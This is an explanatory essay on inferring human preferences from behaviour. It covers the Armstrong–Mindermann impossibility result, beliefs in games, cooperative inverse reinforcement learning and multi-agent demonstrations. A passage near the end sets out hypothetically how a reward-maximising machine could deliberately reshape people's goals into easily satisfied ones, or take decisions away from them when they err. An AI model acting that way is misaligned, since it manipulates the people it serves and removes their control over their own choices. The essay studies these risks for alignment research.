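All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn what they want into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what the observer can infer without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which captures everything rational and irrational about how the person chooses. The planner turns the reward into a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. Even an observer who knows π perfectly still has to work out both p and R.

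Any reward fits the policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Suppose Driver 1 takes the highway when it is empty and the back road otherwise. At least four descriptions fit this behaviour.

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To save time and fuel | Picks the best road |
| To waste time and fuel | Picks the worst road |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
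| To follow exactly this pattern, for its own sake | Picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

Watching the driver on other roads would not help, because each description can be extended to cover whatever the driver does there. This problem is therefore worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which observations in new environments can reduce. The logit formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both the precision λ and the weights leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers exclude the reversed solution by assuming that λ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want.

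An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that it fails to select the right pair:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour. A program for any pair that fits therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
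2. The last two descriptions in the table add only a few lines to a program for the behaviour, so they are among the shortest that fit.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so a person's real wishes and their exact opposites are about equally simple.
4. A description that people would find reasonable has to record where the person makes mistakes and how large they are, which makes it longer.

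The first three steps are proved for a programming language in which these operations are short, but the fourth is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description would need to include such details. But even if the fourth step is wrong, the third means that an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether the driver likes or hates delay.

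### Beliefs about the other players

In a game, the observer also has to know what each player expects the others to do. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house and must call or fold, after which the hand ends. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites, so assuming that people are rational isn't enough to infer what they want.

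The example of the two drivers has the same difficulty. If Driver 1 sometimes takes each road and is indifferent between them, the value of a litre that we infer depends on what Driver 1 believes about Driver 2.

| How often Driver 1 thinks Driver 2 takes the highway | Value of a litre to Driver 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% of days | 7.3 minutes |
| 25% of days | 4 minutes |
| 40% of days | 1.4 minutes |
| 50% of days | 0 minutes |

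If Driver 2 really takes the highway on a quarter of days, an observer who assumes equilibrium picks the second row, because in equilibrium each player's beliefs match what the others do. The corresponding assumption for a single agent is rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. By their count, a model with ten states and two actions has 211 unknown numbers in its rewards, beliefs and discount factor, and behaviour provides only ten numbers from which to infer them.

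False beliefs also affect estimates from real markets. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study that found significant evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King. Assuming unbiased beliefs made competition appear to matter substantially less than it did. The researchers separated payoffs from beliefs by using a factor that changes what a rival is likely to do without directly changing the firm's own profit (an exclusion restriction). They also needed reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of that factor. For artificial agents, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines a related problem: which actions remain possible in new conditions, given that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world.

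More data of the same kind can't settle such cases. Suppose a city could offer Driver 1 a shortcut that saves five minutes but burns an extra litre. The record of trips would be the same whether Driver 1 values a litre at four minutes, or values it at 7.3 minutes and is wrong about Driver 2. Driver 1 would welcome the shortcut in the first case but not in the second. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that in such a situation, any procedure based only on the record has at least a one-half chance of error in one of the two cases. The procedure must behave identically in both, so its chances of being right can't add up to more than 1.

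### Replies to the impossibility result

The impossibility result shows that observers need some assumption about how people choose, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational. In simple cases, a weak assumption may be enough. The condition that people take better actions more often than worse ones excludes a driver who always picks the worst road, and in the roadworks example it fixed the value of a litre at 6.7 minutes.

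An observer could also look at how the agent reaches its decision. If Alice were a program, the observer could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is low. The observer would still have to know that the program's variables mean what their names suggest. If Alice were human, the observer would have to work out what patterns in her brain stand for.

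Many researchers instead add known biases to their models, but a list of biases may be incomplete. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a general principle, resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible ways of saving time and mental effort. For example, a driver who takes the back road out of habit may be avoiding the effort of checking the traffic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the impossibility result, since it favours explanations in which people try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

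People may also make mistakes because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve. It models the person either as a no-regret learner or as someone whose choices approach the best logit policy over time. It proves that some methods let the observer learn the reward with a guaranteed accuracy, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

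The most direct reply is to collect data other than ordinary behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes training a model on tasks where researchers already know the reward or can label it. The model learns to infer rewards from behaviour that includes mistakes. Nisan and Noti's auction experiment could supply such data, because they assigned the bidders' values. A model trained on it could learn that people with low values bid too much, and could correct for this elsewhere if people make the same mistakes outside the laboratory.

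When researchers know what players want, they can also infer what players believe. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players, which assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred how they think the direction of a serve affects their chances. But researchers are seldom this sure of what people want. Asking people helps only if their answers are reliable, and even for language models, the weights on their own and others' money differed between preference tests and games.

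### When the person chooses what to show

Most of these methods assume that people act as if no machine were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the machine as a player too. In its game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. It aims to satisfy the person's desires rather than copy them. If someone wants coffee in the morning, the robot should aim to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

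The person and the robot share a reward, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Suppose the person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half.

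If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each but gains 4.1 from what the robot then makes. For any θ, the total value is 92(1 − θ) if the person makes two staples, 92θ if they make two paperclips, and 51 if they make one of each. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that saw one of each and expected the person to ignore its response would conclude that θ is exactly one half.

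Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning which parts of a grid a person liked. A person who maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A person who was trying to teach also visited another good area. Across 500 sets of weights, the robot made better choices and estimated the weights more accurately after the teaching demonstrations. The people were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show how real people teach.

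The optimal strategies assume that the person and the robot can agree in advance how to act and how to interpret each other, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible. If several pairs of strategies are equally good, each side has to guess which one the other is using, just as the two drivers have to guess who will take the highway. The impossibility result also still applies, because the robot needs to know how the person chooses what to show.

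### When people want different things

Teaching the machine is in everybody's interest only if they all want it to do the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending their game to groups with competing aims, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies such a game. In it, several people first demonstrate what they like, and a robot then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. Each person cares about their own utility, so each may have a reason to mislead the robot.

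Suppose two people share a self-driving car that copies the average fuel use of their demonstration trips. One uses 2 litres and the other wants the car to use 3. If both are honest, the car will use 2.5. The second person can bring the average to 3 by using 4 litres on the demonstration trip. A person in a larger group can do the same by exaggerating more.

No rule for combining demonstrations removes the problem entirely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard proved that if a group uses a rule without randomness to choose among three or more outcomes, either one person decides everything or someone can sometimes gain by acting strategically. Fickinger and colleagues show that his result applies to demonstrations when people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration itself.

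However, misleading demonstrations can be costly. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, let each person maximise

β × (utility of the demonstration) + (utility of what the robot does next),

where β is how much the demonstration itself matters. Suppose three people choose among three options by majority, with ties broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two choose this person's second and third options. Choosing honestly produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while choosing the second option makes it win, which is worth 0.4. If the demonstration doesn't matter, this person should mislead the robot. If β is 1, honesty gives a total of 0.83 and misleading the robot gives 0.8. Over all possible sets of values, the share that could make someone want to mislead the robot falls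 from a third to a ninth.

Even honest demonstrations may fail to reveal a good compromise. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also propose a procedure that rewards people only for options they haven't chosen before, which gives them a reason to reveal their full ranking.

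An observer of equilibrium play can lose the protection that comes from lies making the liar worse off. If both drivers value a litre of fuel at four minutes and take the highway on a quarter of days, each is indifferent between the roads. Driver 1 could start taking the highway on 40 per cent of days without being worse off, as long as Driver 2 didn't react. An observer who estimated separate weights for the drivers would then conclude that a litre is worth only 1.4 minutes to Driver 2, because each driver's estimated weights depend on the other's behaviour. If the city used these estimates to decide who should get help with fuel costs, Driver 1 could make Driver 2 look less deserving.

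### Constraints and bargaining power

Even if everyone is honest and rational, weights inferred from equilibrium play may reflect people's circumstances as much as their values. Suppose a litre of petrol costs €1 and is worth four minutes to Driver 1 and eight to Driver 2, and both care about fuel only because of the money. A minute is then worth 25 cents to Driver 1 and 12.5 cents to Driver 2. Having the highway alone saves ten minutes and burns an extra litre, so it is worth €1.50 to Driver 1 and 25 cents to Driver 2. A city that maximised the sum of these amounts would always give the highway to Driver 1. But Driver 2 may dislike delay just as much and simply be poorer. Fickinger and colleagues note that willingness to pay is hard to link to utility when people have unequal wealth.

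Bargaining power can have a similar effect. In the ultimatum game, someone who accepts 30 per cent of the money must have an α of at most 0.75 in Fehr and Schmidt's model, where α measures dislike of being behind. Now suppose the sum is €10, and the responder needs the money tonight to avoid a €5 late fee. If the responder doesn't count the fee when comparing the two players' payoffs, accepting implies only that

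0.3 − 0.4α ≥ −0.5,

so α could be as high as 2. An observer who didn't know about the fee would think that the responder cared less about fairness than they might.

Regret-based methods avoid some of these mistakes, such as treating Driver 2's avoidance of an occupied highway as a preference for the back road. But they can separate what people want from what others allow them to do only when the model of the game includes the relevant limits. Leaving out a late fee or a strict employer affects the estimates in the same way as leaving out any other feature.

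People's preferences may also adapt over time to what is available to them, an argument that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. After ten years on the back road, Driver 2 might no longer want the highway even if Driver 1 moved away. The weights would then correctly describe what Driver 2 wants now, but a city that relied on them would have no reason to give Driver 2 a turn on the highway.

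### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI developers shouldn't make satisfying preferences their goal. They point out that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a utility function doesn't record. For example, one driver may save fuel because it is expensive and another because it pollutes. Both could put the same weight on litres, but if petrol stations began selling an equally expensive fuel that didn't pollute, only the first driver would still try to save it.

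They also argue that people sometimes can't compare their values. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom might find neither option better, but not find them equally good either. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it always ranks one option higher or makes them exactly equal. If drivers can't compare time with fuel over some range, their use of both roads in equilibrium doesn't imply an exact exchange rate, but an observer who assumes they find the roads equally good will calculate one. Shapley's games with vector payoffs allow for values that can't be compared, since their equilibria don't depend on an exchange rate.

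Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be adequate in narrow settings such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. The two drivers are therefore among the easier cases. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to meet the standards that people would agree a good assistant should meet. Such an assistant would leave hard choices to the user and might refuse to harm others. They argue that people who rate language models' answers already judge them by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the ratings are evidence more of those standards than of what the raters personally want.

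Several recent papers develop the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods treat preferences, and the values behind them, as if they were fixed and the same for everyone. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) calls for treating alignment as a dynamic, social process. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want. A navigation app that kept recommending the back road might eventually make drivers prefer it, and judged by their inferred weights, the app would then appear to have served them well.

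Armstrong and Mindermann show how a machine might come to change people's goals deliberately. Suppose it thinks there is a small chance that people's real values are whatever they pursue after being influenced. If it can give them a goal that is very easy to satisfy, the potential reward may be large enough to outweigh the small chance. A machine that maximises someone's inferred reward could also gain by taking decisions away from them whenever they make mistakes.

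*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes minimum requirements that an AI system must never violate, and acknowledges that they would rule out many preferences people really have. Above that minimum, the system could still accommodate a wide range of values. A city might decide, for instance, that no driver should always get the slow road, and use the inferred exchange rates only to choose among plans that meet this condition. The drivers' behaviour couldn't show whether the condition itself was fair.
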